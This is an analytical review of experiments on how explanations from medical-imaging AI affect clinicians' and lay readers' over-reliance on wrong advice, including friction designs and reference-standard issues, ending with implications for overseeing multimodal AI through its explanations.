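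The overall figures also imply a lot of under-reliance. If optometrists were right in 60% of cases and the AI was right in 80% of the same cases, they must have rejected at least a quarter of its correct advice. If they had also corrected all its mistakes, that share would have been half. Post-hoc explanations also made them accept more of its wrong advice.

An optometrist needs an explanation most when the AI uses information she lacks, but that is also when she is least able to tell whether the explanation is sound. Her knowledge of the patient and the clinic helps only if the explanation reveals an assumption she can recognise as false. Intrinsic explanations might reveal such assumptions more often because they show what the model actually used, which could be why only post-hoc explanations increased over-reliance. But even the intrinsic explanations didn't make the optometrists more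 accurate.

### What it takes to check an explanation

Both studies point to a general argument. An explanation can work as a check only if the reader can judge it independently of the AI. Probability theory shows why. Before reading an explanation, a user can express her trust in the AI as odds, meaning the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. What she notices about the explanation should change those odds as follows:

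$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{what she notices} \mid \text{AI right})}{P(\text{what she notices} \mid \text{AI wrong})}$$

The AI in the mole experiment was right on ten images and wrong on two, so the odds that it is right start at 5 to 1. A lay person may notice only that the explanation is fluent and mentions real features of the mole. GPT-4V could write such text for almost any diagnosis, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds should stay at 5 to 1. If the text makes her more likely to agree with the AI, it has persuaded her without giving her any evidence about this particular case.

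Suppose instead that the reader knows enough to find flaws in 10% of the explanations for right diagnoses and 60% of those for wrong ones (these numbers are invented). When she finds a flaw, the odds that the AI is right fall to 5 × 10/60, or about 0.8 to 1, and she should doubt it. When she finds none, the odds rise to 5 × 90/40, or about 11 to 1. The same text is now informative solely because of what she knows.

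Someone with that much knowledge could sometimes make the diagnosis without help, and then the explanation adds little. But checking a finding can be much easier than spotting it, as with the boxed rib fracture in the Prinster experiment. With the lopsided mole, the asymmetry is easy to see, but the whole diagnosis is deciding whether it means cancer, and the explanation doesn't make that any easier.

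### Specialists follow wrong advice too

Knowledge alone does not keep readers from following wrong advice. The experienced radiologists in the Dratsch and Spitzer experiments followed much of it, and so did Chanda's dermatologists. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians' resilience contrasts with earlier findings outside dermatology.

Specialists may have the knowledge to catch the AI's errors but not use it. In the Prinster experiment, physicians barely slowed down when the AI's advice was wrong. A busy specialist who has seen the AI get many cases right has a reason to skim.

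They may also misread the same images as the AI, in which case they will find its explanation convincing for the same reasons that the AI made the mistake. Xu's team saw hints that the AI tended to do better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and worse when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A specialist's independent judgement is probably most useful in these atypical or unexpected cases.

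Knowledge therefore seems necessary for using an explanation as a check, but it isn't sufficient. How much it helps is still uncertain, because the groups compared so far differ in other ways too. Physicians differ from lay people in age, habits and confidence, and in Xu's study they also had a different task. A cleaner experiment would give lay people the same moles, AI and written explanations, but teach a random half of them what benign moles can look like. If the taught half rejected more of the wrong diagnoses than the other half did, without also rejecting more of the right ones, the improvement could be attributed to the extra knowledge.

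## Displays designed to make readers check the AI

Some designers add friction, meaning anything that makes agreeing with the AI slower or less automatic, to get specialists to check its advice against what they know. Some designs require specialists to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Others withhold the AI's answer and show evidence for each possible diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues' review includes six studies that explicitly tested safety. They count only two as positive, and both used friction. However, the AI in those two studies did not give a verdict that could be wrong.

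### Making people think first

Before AI, doctors already used checklists, paused to reconsider a diagnosis, or made themselves rule out an alternative before settling on an answer. These methods are called cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied them to AI advice. They argued that people rarely weigh each explanation on its merits and instead follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is, so a better explanation does little for someone who isn't reading it closely.

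Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, right on 75% of meals, listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour as its explanation. Some people saw all this immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs:

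- They answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice from the start picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

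People with forcing followed wrong advice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so people with forcing must also have made less use of right advice. The figures imply that they picked the right ingredient on about 67% of meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% without forcing. By this rough calculation, *d′* rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Forcing seems to have improved people's judgement of the advice as well as making them less willing to agree with it, which few of the explanations tested on medical images have done.

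But these errors were unusually easy to check. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so anyone who compared its list with the photograph could see that, for example, the rice was missing. Radiologists seldom get such an obvious sign of an error. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

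The effect of forcing may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking and concluded that those who enjoyed it more benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. For the ingredient alone, though, both groups gained about equally (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

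### Should the radiologist or the AI go first?

Making readers answer before they see the AI's output is the easiest kind of forcing to add to a hospital's software. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI, which the company was considering deploying, gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above.

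Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their findings before revealing the output, and could then change them. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 other experts. The results are most reliable for findings on which radiologists usually agree, and the table gives those results beside the figures from the meal experiment.

| Experiment | When people saw the AI's advice | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when it was wrong |
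|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | Immediately | about 72% | 8% |
| Meals | With forcing | about 67% | 27% |
| Dog X-rays | Immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Dog X-rays | After their own answer | 94% | 66% |

On the X-rays, radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI a little less, whether it was right or wrong. Treating the figures as acceptance rates gives a *d′* (how well they told right advice from wrong) of about 2.1 when they saw the AI's answer first and 2.0 when they answered first. Most of that *d′* reflects the radiologists' own skill, since the great majority of findings were plainly absent. Answering first apparently made them less willing to agree, but no better at spotting errors. The four-point gain on wrong advice is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

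The red triangles provide clearer evidence of the AI's influence. Findings that the AI scores at 59% and 61% should look much alike, but only one gets a triangle. When radiologists saw the AI's output immediately, their chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold for a triangle. The jump was 11 points for radiologists who answered before seeing the output. Because they hardly ever changed their answers afterward, most of their jump probably reflects differences in the X-rays, and the other group's extra 13 points look like the effect of the triangle. This extra influence was mainly on findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

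In this study, answering before seeing the AI's output barely helped radiologists catch findings the AI had missed, even though a reader who has already recorded a lesion might be expected to keep it when the AI shows nothing. On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists missed 27% of those the AI had missed when they saw its output immediately, and 25% when they answered first. The Nottingham mammogram readers were misled by this kind of error. With so few radiologists in the study, however, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

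The radiologists who answered first largely ignored the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Radiologists in Pesapane's mammogram study also answered first, but those who had graded correctly switched to a planted wrong grade about a third of the time. Perhaps the results differ because one grade is easier to reconsider than a list of 33 findings.

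Few other studies have compared the two orders. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians, and found only one that did. Xu's later skin experiments found no significant difference in final accuracy between the two orders.

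### Similar cases for both diagnoses

The similar images in Xu's study could only support the AI's diagnosis. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), one of the two studies that Ud Din's review counts as positive for safety, tested a more balanced display. Sixteen orthopaedists (ten specialists and six residents) read 18 spine X-rays and decided whether each showed a fracture. For each X-ray, the system then showed the doctor three similar ones with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one with the opposite diagnosis. The system never gave its own diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer.

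Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues call this increase significant, but the original paper reports that it wasn't (p = 0.53). That p-value comes from a test that ignores the pairing of each doctor's first and final answers. A paired test on the 16 answers that changed, 11 for the better and five for the worse, gives a p-value of about 0.21, also not significant. The confusion may come from a related odds ratio that the paper calls significant, but a confidence interval calculated from the paper's counts includes 1 (no effect).

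Cabitza and colleagues greatly overstate the benefit when they write that the system helped avoid one potential mistake in every six aided diagnoses. They derive this figure from an effect size for specialists. Ten specialists made 180 diagnoses, so at that rate the system would have prevented about 30 mistakes. The whole group corrected only 11, and the net reduction was six mistakes in 288 diagnoses, or one in 48.

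The study can't show how doctors respond to wrong advice, because the AI gave none. The nearest equivalent is two X-rays for which the system found misleading similar cases. One had a fracture that was hard to see, but the most similar cases had no fracture. The other was normal, but its closest match had a fracture. Cabitza and colleagues say such matches could mislead doctors, but they don't report how accurate the doctors were on these two X-rays.

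The display did little harm, since only five of the 227 answers that began right ended up wrong. But it also left 50 of the 61 initially wrong answers uncorrected. Ordinary AI advice can help more. Jin's neurosurgeons gained about five points from seeing the AI's answer, compared with two here, although the tasks were different. Withholding the AI's answer prevents readers from relying on it too much, but they also lose the benefit of an answer that is usually right.

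### Heatmaps for opposing diagnoses

The other study the review counts as positive is Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), *From Oracular to Judicial*. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists (the review reports ten) first diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays of possible vertebral fractures without AI. They then saw AI heatmaps supporting each of the opposing diagnoses, without a recommendation, and answered again.

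Methods such as Grad-CAM will draw a heatmap for any diagnosis. Showing readers one map for each of two opposing diagnoses lets them see that the system can produce support for either. Fregosi and Cabitza, in *A Frictional Design Approach*, expect this to make people compare the arguments and take responsibility for the decision. They also warn that the explanation for the wrong answer may be more convincing. The display helps only if the evidence for the true diagnosis usually looks stronger to the reader. Fractures pose a further difficulty because a healthy spine has no lesion for a "no fracture" map to mark.

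Experienced readers became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced readers benefited less. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that weighing two maps may have overloaded the less experienced readers. The experienced readers' result needs repeating because it is close to the usual significance threshold and comes from one subgroup of 16 people. The abstract also reports an overall accuracy increase of 0.24 without giving a unit. If that means 24 percentage points, the gain was more than ten times the gain from the similar-case display.

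This study also doesn't measure how often readers reject wrong advice. Its abstract describes only a comparison with the readers' own first answers, although the review describes the results as better than those of ordinary single-prediction displays. Some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. To test what the opposing maps add, researchers would need to show another group the usual verdict with one map, use a model that is sometimes wrong, and compare readers' accuracy separately on its right and wrong answers. Fregosi and Cabitza planned a roughly similar comparison between a group shown opposing arguments and a group shown a plain AI verdict, but the task was to judge whether sentences were hate speech.

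### Images altered to change the diagnosis

A counterfactual image is the patient's own scan with the smallest change that gives a different diagnosis. If *x* is the original image, *f* the AI's diagnosis and *d* a measure of how much two images differ, the ideal counterfactual is

$$x' = \arg\min_z\, d(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

A second network usually generates the altered image, and developers try to keep it realistic. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia, the altered X-ray might show the same chest with a hazy patch removed.

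Counterfactual images could, in principle, expose errors that a heatmap can't, such as those of Jabbour's model that responded to a filter over the whole X-ray. A good counterfactual might remove the filter and leave the lungs unchanged, which would strongly suggest that the model wasn't relying on signs of disease. Counterfactuals could also help when the AI finds nothing to mark. If it classifies a mammogram as normal, an altered version could show what it would have classified as cancer. A radiologist might then notice that the real lesion looks suspicious in a different way.

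Nobody seems to have tested these possibilities properly with clinicians. Ud Din's review, which covers studies up to November 2025, lists five that used counterfactuals. According to the review, only one of them, the study of opposing heatmaps, included an explicit safety test, and that study didn't alter the X-rays. In the largest of the other four, 118 people saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust is useful only if it is warranted.

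Comparing the AI's answer with an alternative may also help people make decisions without the AI. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 participants, these explanations improved people's ability to decide independently more than explanations of the AI's choice alone did, without making their decisions less accurate. People who keep their own skills should be better able to notice when the AI is wrong.

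### What friction costs

Veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI averaged 191 seconds per X-ray, compared with 189 for those who saw it immediately, but individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) points out that requiring clinicians to read independently, or delaying the AI's findings, reduces the efficiency gains from AI. Neither fracture study gives a usable estimate of how much time these designs add.

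Readers also like these displays less. The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw it immediately (p = 0.11). They also rated its help with speed lower, at 2.5 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale, even though both groups took about the same time. In the meal experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex, and people with more trust in the system or a greater liking for it tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a display by user satisfaction might therefore reject the safer one.

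Having radiologists answer before seeing the AI had another drawback. When they reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had answered first said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who had seen the AI immediately. These estimates are rough, but disagreement with an AI is a sensible reason to consult someone, and people who have already committed to an answer may be less inclined to do so.

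Friction also makes readers follow correct advice less often. By the break-even rule, forcing in the meal experiment improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. For having the radiologist answer first on the dog X-rays, the threshold is about 33%, but the AI was wrong on only 6% of all findings. If mistakes made when the AI was wrong did ten times as much harm as mistakes made when it was right, that threshold would fall to about 5%, and having the radiologist answer first would slightly reduce total harm.

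The benefits could also fade if readers learn to enter a quick guess when they must answer before seeing the AI, or to click straight away when they must request its advice. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians for long enough to see whether explanations lose their effect through fatigue. In the veterinary experiment, the two groups' opinions of the AI diverged within 40 X-rays. Their ratings of its usefulness differed by less than ten points over the first five images and by as much as 30 points over the last five.

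## What the studies agree on and where they differ

The main experiments tested different explanations on different people, and several reported only overall accuracy. In the table comparing them, the figures are differences in accuracy between readers who had the explanation and readers who had only the AI's advice, unless a cell gives another measure.

| Experiment and readers | Images | Explanation | Advice tested without explanation? | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
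|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane: 6 radiologists | Mammograms | Heatmap | Yes, but always earlier | Not compared | Followed 17.8% of wrong grades, against 36.1% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi: 92 radiologists | Mammograms | Hand-drawn heatmap, feature chart | Yes | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Jabbour: 457 hospital clinicians | Chest X-rays with case notes | Heatmap | Yes | +1.5 points (standard model) | +2.3 points (biased model), not significant |
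| Jin: 35 neurosurgeons | Brain MRI | Heatmap | Yes, but always earlier | +0.8 points over all cases, not significant | Not separated |
| Prinster: 220 physicians | Chest X-rays | Box or example image | No | Boxes 7.5 points better than examples | Boxes 2.5 points worse, not significant |
| Kayser: 85 students and doctors | Chest X-rays | Heatmap, text or both | Yes | Better explanations raised accuracy | Text alone 6 to 7 points worse than displays with a heatmap |
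| Spitzer: 101 radiologists | CT and MRI cases | Step-by-step text | Only a short output, often with some reasoning | Accepted 92%, against 89% | Accepted 30%, against 28% |
| Chanda (2024): 116 clinicians | Skin lesions | Named features with outlines | Yes, but always earlier | Agreed with about 82%, against 80% | Agreed with 67.9%, against 63.0%, not significant |
| Xu: 623 lay people | Moles | Text | Yes | +4.8 points, not significant | −6.5 points, not significant |
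| Xu: 153 primary care physicians | Skin diseases | Text | Yes | About −10 points, not significant | Little change |
| Gomez: 87 optometrists | Eye care data | Intrinsic or post-hoc | Yes | No overall gain in accuracy | More over-reliance with post-hoc explanations |

The studies agree most about the effect of the AI's advice. In a scoping review covering medical decisions of all kinds, Jackson and colleagues report that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. Explanations usually made less difference than the advice, and when they had an effect, they often made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

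Pesapane's experiment is the exception, with a large fall in errors. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, which isn't in the table, radiologists also missed fewer cancers when the AI drew boxes. Both experiments had only five or six readers, who always saw the explanations last. The experiments in the table that randomised the order, or gave each display to a separate group, found no clear overall fall in how often people followed wrong advice.

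### What the systematic review counted

The systematic review by Ud Din and colleagues gives a much more favourable impression. It covers 51 studies with 861 participants and a median of ten clinicians per study. The reviewers rated 31 studies (60%) as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low. These add up to 52, so they seem to have counted one study twice. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so the 60% partly reflects how small these studies are.

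The reviewers then classified the result of every study that measured an outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

More trust in the AI counts as a positive result here, whether or not that trust was warranted. Only the safety row is relevant to catching errors, and its two positive results come from the friction designs in which the AI gave no verdict.

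The two negative studies also have problems. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia whether they agreed with AI predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. The clinicians saw a table of data on each patient, including measurements taken from the chest X-ray, with three kinds of explanation. Each clinician judged ten patients. The AI was right about the first five and wrong about the last five.

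Ud Din and colleagues report 86% compliance "even on deliberately misclassified cases", but the 86% is the clinicians' average agreement with the AI over all ten cases. Ten clinicians judged ten cases each and agreed with the AI in 86 of the 100 judgements. Only 50 judgements were about correct predictions, so the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

That is a lot of over-reliance, but the experiment can't show that the explanations caused it, because nobody saw a prediction without them. The clinicians also didn't give their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision about the patient during the pandemic. Two clinicians who talked through their reasoning seemed to find these cases harder, so some may have been borderline patients for whom either decision would have been reasonable.

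In the other negative study, more detail went with lower accuracy. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without AI, then ten in each of four conditions with more and more information:

- the AI's diagnosis, with which they were 73.6% accurate
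- the diagnosis with a probability for each class, which made almost no difference
- the same with the tumour's estimated location, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points compared with the diagnosis alone
- the same with high-confidence and low-confidence areas of the tumour marked, which lowered it by 6.8 points

Even so, clinicians did better in every condition with AI than without it. With the fullest display, they took longer, found the system harder to understand and agreed with it slightly less. Automation bias should have made them agree more. Since the AI was 81% accurate in the team's own tests, clinicians who became warier could easily have lost accuracy by rejecting correct diagnoses. Wariness doesn't explain the drop when the location was first shown, because average agreement hardly changed. Tiredness might have contributed, because the order was fixed, or the AI may have done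 worse on that set of ten images. The preprint doesn't give separate results for right and wrong advice.

So neither negative study shows that adding an explanation made clinicians accept more wrong advice. The remaining two safety studies are also inconclusive. One found that explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, and the other found no effect from coloured heatmaps among 16 orthopaedists. The review excluded explanations made by hand, so it left out the mammography experiment with 92 radiologists, a much larger test of over-reliance than any of the six studies.

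### Larger studies, mixed results

Of the 45 larger studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 13 measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

The five studies that found improvements are weaker evidence than they seem. In an experiment by Gaube's team, arrows helped non-radiologists read chest X-rays, but every AI suggestion was right, so the experiment could not test whether arrows help people catch errors. Prinster's study had no group without explanations, so it showed only that boxes did better than example images. The other three include Senoner's lung lesion experiment, in which radiologists gained 4.7 points from heatmaps. Jabbour's and Jin's studies are among those that found no effect. Two studies found harm, including one that gave specialist optometrists ambiguous AI outputs.

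The scoping review also lists three studies in which explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, but one of them is again Prinster's. In two others, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, as good explanations should. Those results are about trust, though, and the radiographers in Rainey's experiment still followed some of a poor AI's mistakes after losing trust in it.

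### Explanation type and expertise

Ud Din and colleagues think the type of explanation matters most, and that examples and clinical concepts work better than heatmaps. Their best comparison comes from three small studies of radiologists reading prostate MRI. Ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, and in a companion study another ten did not find more lesions when they used heatmaps. Seven radiologists who had explanations based on clinical concepts scored the lesions more accurately. The studies had different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the reason their results differed.

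The case for examples is weaker. In both studies with positive safety results, the examples came without a verdict, which could explain why people didn't become complacent. When examples came with a verdict, they didn't protect people from wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of Xu's lay participants more when it came with similar images than with heatmaps, and Prinster's physicians followed wrong advice about as often with an example as with a box. The type of explanation does seem to affect how strongly it pushes people towards the AI's answer, since text had the largest effect on Xu's lay participants, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

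Expertise predicts who will be misled by wrong advice better than it predicts the effect of explanations. The most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment resisted wrong suggestions best, and Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. But nine studies found little difference between experts and non-experts in the overall benefit from AI, six found that non-experts benefited more, and two found that experts benefited more.

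Spitzer's radiologists and Chanda's dermatologists did not reject more wrong advice when they had an explanation, though they should have if expertise let people use explanations as a check. In one study that the scoping review cites, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. The contrast between Kayser's students and Spitzer's radiologists suggests that expertise may protect people from a persuasive explanation, but it may not help them learn anything from the explanation.

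### Planted errors, fixed orders and error rates

In Pesapane's experiment, planted errors may have made heatmaps look more helpful than they are, because the maps probably came from the unaltered model. Prinster and Rezazade Mehrizi also planted errors, but with explanations made to match them, and found no such benefit. The benefit seems to depend on whether the explanation contradicts the advice. When a model makes its own mistakes, as in the experiments by Kayser, Chanda and Xu, the explanation usually supports them.

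Showing explanations last could plausibly account for some of the positive results. Pesapane's and Bernstein's studies and Chanda's eye-tracking study all used this order and found an improvement. Jin's and Rezaeian's studies and Chanda's first study also used it, but found no improvement or a decline. A fixed order therefore makes a result less reliable, but we can't tell from the order alone in which direction the result is wrong.

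If the AI's error rate differs between studies, one paper could report that explanations help and another that they cause over-reliance, even though people behaved identically. By the break-even rule, for example, the text in Xu's mole experiment would raise lay people's overall accuracy if the AI erred on 10% of images and lower it if the AI erred on half. The actual error rates ranged from 3 wrong answers in 25 for Jin's neurosurgeons to half of all cases for the clinicians in Pavia. This variation probably explains more of the disagreement about overall accuracy than the other reasons do. It can't explain why Pesapane and Rezazade Mehrizi disagree, because both looked at errors people made when the AI's advice was wrong.

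### Is the answer cheaper to check?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation is faithful. Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI draws the path, they can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall.

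Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results, mostly from outside medicine, by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

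Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the likely benefit. When they varied both in a maze task, explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. If they are right, a radiologist who skims a heatmap may be making a sensible choice, because studying it would take time and wouldn't settle the diagnosis.

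Explanations of medical images are rarely as conclusive as a line through a maze. The closest is a box around a real rib fracture, which lets the reader see the break. Even in the maze, checking the path can confirm the AI's answer more easily than it can rule it out. A path that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but there might still be another way out. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights the collar bone is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia, but the patient may still have it, so the doctor has to start again from the X-ray.

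Fok and Weld also describe a harder maze with three exits, where the AI's task is to find the closest one. They predict that drawing the path to the exit it picks won't help much, because people would need to see all three paths to compare them. Most diagnosis is like this, because evidence for one disease often doesn't rule out the others, as in Kayser's misleading cases.

A recent experiment with text suggests that making a check faster isn't enough. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third a language model's explanation. The acceptance rates in the table are estimates from the published averages.

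| What participants saw | Seconds per answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 83.1% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 80.8% |

The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time, but people with explanations accepted far more wrong answers. Estimated *d′*, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three groups, at about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept an answer, and the differences in overall accuracy weren't significant.

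The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. Participants also couldn't open the article, while a radiologist always has the scan. Even so, the result fits another from 2025, described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). In that study, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less over-reliance. Evidence from outside the AI seems to be a better check on its answers than its own argument.

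Of the candidate reasons, the difficulty of checking the advice best explains why explanations of medical images so often help people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of the experiments in the first table deliberately varied this difficulty.

### Who decides that the AI was wrong

Every figure for over-reliance also depends on the reference standard. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two standards and got very different results. Their readers, 51 Hungarian high-school students, judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI, 28 days apart and in random order. The AI always came with a heatmap, so the study doesn't test explanations.

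The first standard was the labels that came with the public X-ray collection. For the second, a radiologist and two trainees regraded the images. They graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, between healthy and diseased, and the main analysis excluded those. The AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% by the original labels, a significant gain. On the remaining 27 images, accuracy by the new grades rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which wasn't significant in the main analysis.

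Over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% after the doubtful images were dropped, and to 7.8% after the rest were relabelled. These percentages are shares of all decisions, including those where the AI was right, so they also fall when the AI makes fewer errors. The paper's counts can be used to calculate how often students accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong.

| Reference standard | Images | AI errors | Over-reliance, share of all decisions | Wrong advice accepted |
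|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 15 | 15.6% | 52% |
| Original labels, doubtful images dropped | 27 | 7 | 11.4% | 44% |
| New panel, doubtful images dropped | 27 | 6 | 7.8% | 35% |
| New panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | 50 | 15 | 13.9% | 46% |
| New panel, doubtful images counted as diseased | 50 | 20 | 20.9% | 52% |

The last two rows show that a new standard can raise the rate of over-reliance above the rate with the original labels, as it does when the doubtful knees count as diseased. The new panel's labels aren't clearly better than the original ones. Its members agreed only slightly on the exact grade before they discussed the cases (a kappa of 0.18), and Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the panel corrected the original labels.

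Published rates of over-reliance are least certain where experts can disagree about whether the AI was wrong. A biopsy gives a fairly firm answer about whether a lesion is cancer, but choosing a BI-RADS category or identifying pneumonia on an X-ray often depends on expert judgement. Kayser's three radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present. The students' results come from untrained readers and a grading scale known for its vague boundaries, so the problem may be smaller elsewhere.

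Bad labels can also make explanations appear to have an effect they don't have. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of right advice by eight points and have no effect on acceptance of wrong advice. If the AI was actually right in a quarter of the cases where its advice was labelled wrong, explanations will appear to increase over-reliance by two points. Several differences in the first table are about that small.

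Fok and Weld object to these measures even when the labels are perfect, because the measures depend on an outcome that nobody knew at the time. They would call reliance appropriate if, given what was known, the AI was more likely than the person to be right. By the original labels, the AI in the knee experiment was right on 70% of the images and the students alone on about 60%, so following the AI was a reasonable policy. This definition is fairer to the person reading the images, but someone who always deferred to a more accurate AI would meet it without ever catching an error.

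## What this means for overseeing multimodal AI through its explanations

A multimodal AI system combines several kinds of data, such as a scan, a patient's notes and a table of test results, into one answer. A common proposal for overseeing such systems is to have them state their reasons, which a person reads before approving or rejecting the answer. Developers already build models with this kind of review in mind. The chest X-ray model in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) writes out a stepwise interpretation modelled on a radiologist's, including its uncertainty and a list of possible diagnoses. Its developers first trained it on examples of such reasoning, then rewarded it for naming the right abnormalities. Rewarding correct findings doesn't ensure that the model reached them through the steps it wrote.

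The reader studies test this proposal fairly directly. Their most common result was that giving reasons makes people more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. The same result appeared when members of the public checked answers about science articles, so it probably doesn't depend on anything specific to scans. Omissions should also be a problem beyond scans. Readers in Nottingham did badly on cancers the AI hadn't marked, and someone approving an AI's summary of a long file can't check the AI's reasons for leaving something out, because the AI gives none.

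### Where the imaging evidence may not apply

Most of the imaging tasks had a single answer to accept or reject, but a multimodal system might write a whole report. If each of ten statements in a report independently has a 97% chance of being right, 26% of reports will contain at least one error. The reader has to find the wrong statement, so being able to approve or reject only the whole report isn't enough. Open-ended work could also make people more careful, if they have to write something themselves instead of just clicking "accept".

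Much of the imaging evidence also concerns heatmaps and boxes, while vision-language models produce explanations in fluent text. In Kayser's X-ray experiment, text explanations made wrong advice harder to reject than heatmaps did. The imaging experiments used text from models that are now old, and newer models may produce more persuasive explanations for both right and wrong answers.

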